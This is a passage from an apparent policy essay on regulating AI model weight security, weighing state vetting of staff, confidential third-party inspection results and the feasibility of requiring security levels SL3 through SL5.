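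Closer cooperation would also give the state more power over the companies. Officials who vet a developer's staff could block people for political reasons. The Commerce Department's licensing order of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone. The order concerned foreign users, not weight security, but it shows how quickly a national security decision can interrupt a company's business. A law could reduce the danger by giving employees a right of appeal and by separating the officials who inspect security from those who decide which models a company may sell.

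Publishing every weakness would help attackers, but the public cannot judge a company that blacks out most of its caveats. An inspector with access to the full documents could publish an overall result, such as whether a company had reached SL3, without revealing how to defeat its controls. The public would have to trust the inspector, but the result would be better evidence than a rating from two unnamed people.

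The objections are weakest at SL3, because companies can reach it without government secrets or new types of chip, and outside auditors can check most of it. Government teams would need to test a company's SL4 security before anyone could have much confidence in it. Requiring SL5 now would make little sense, because no company could comply.
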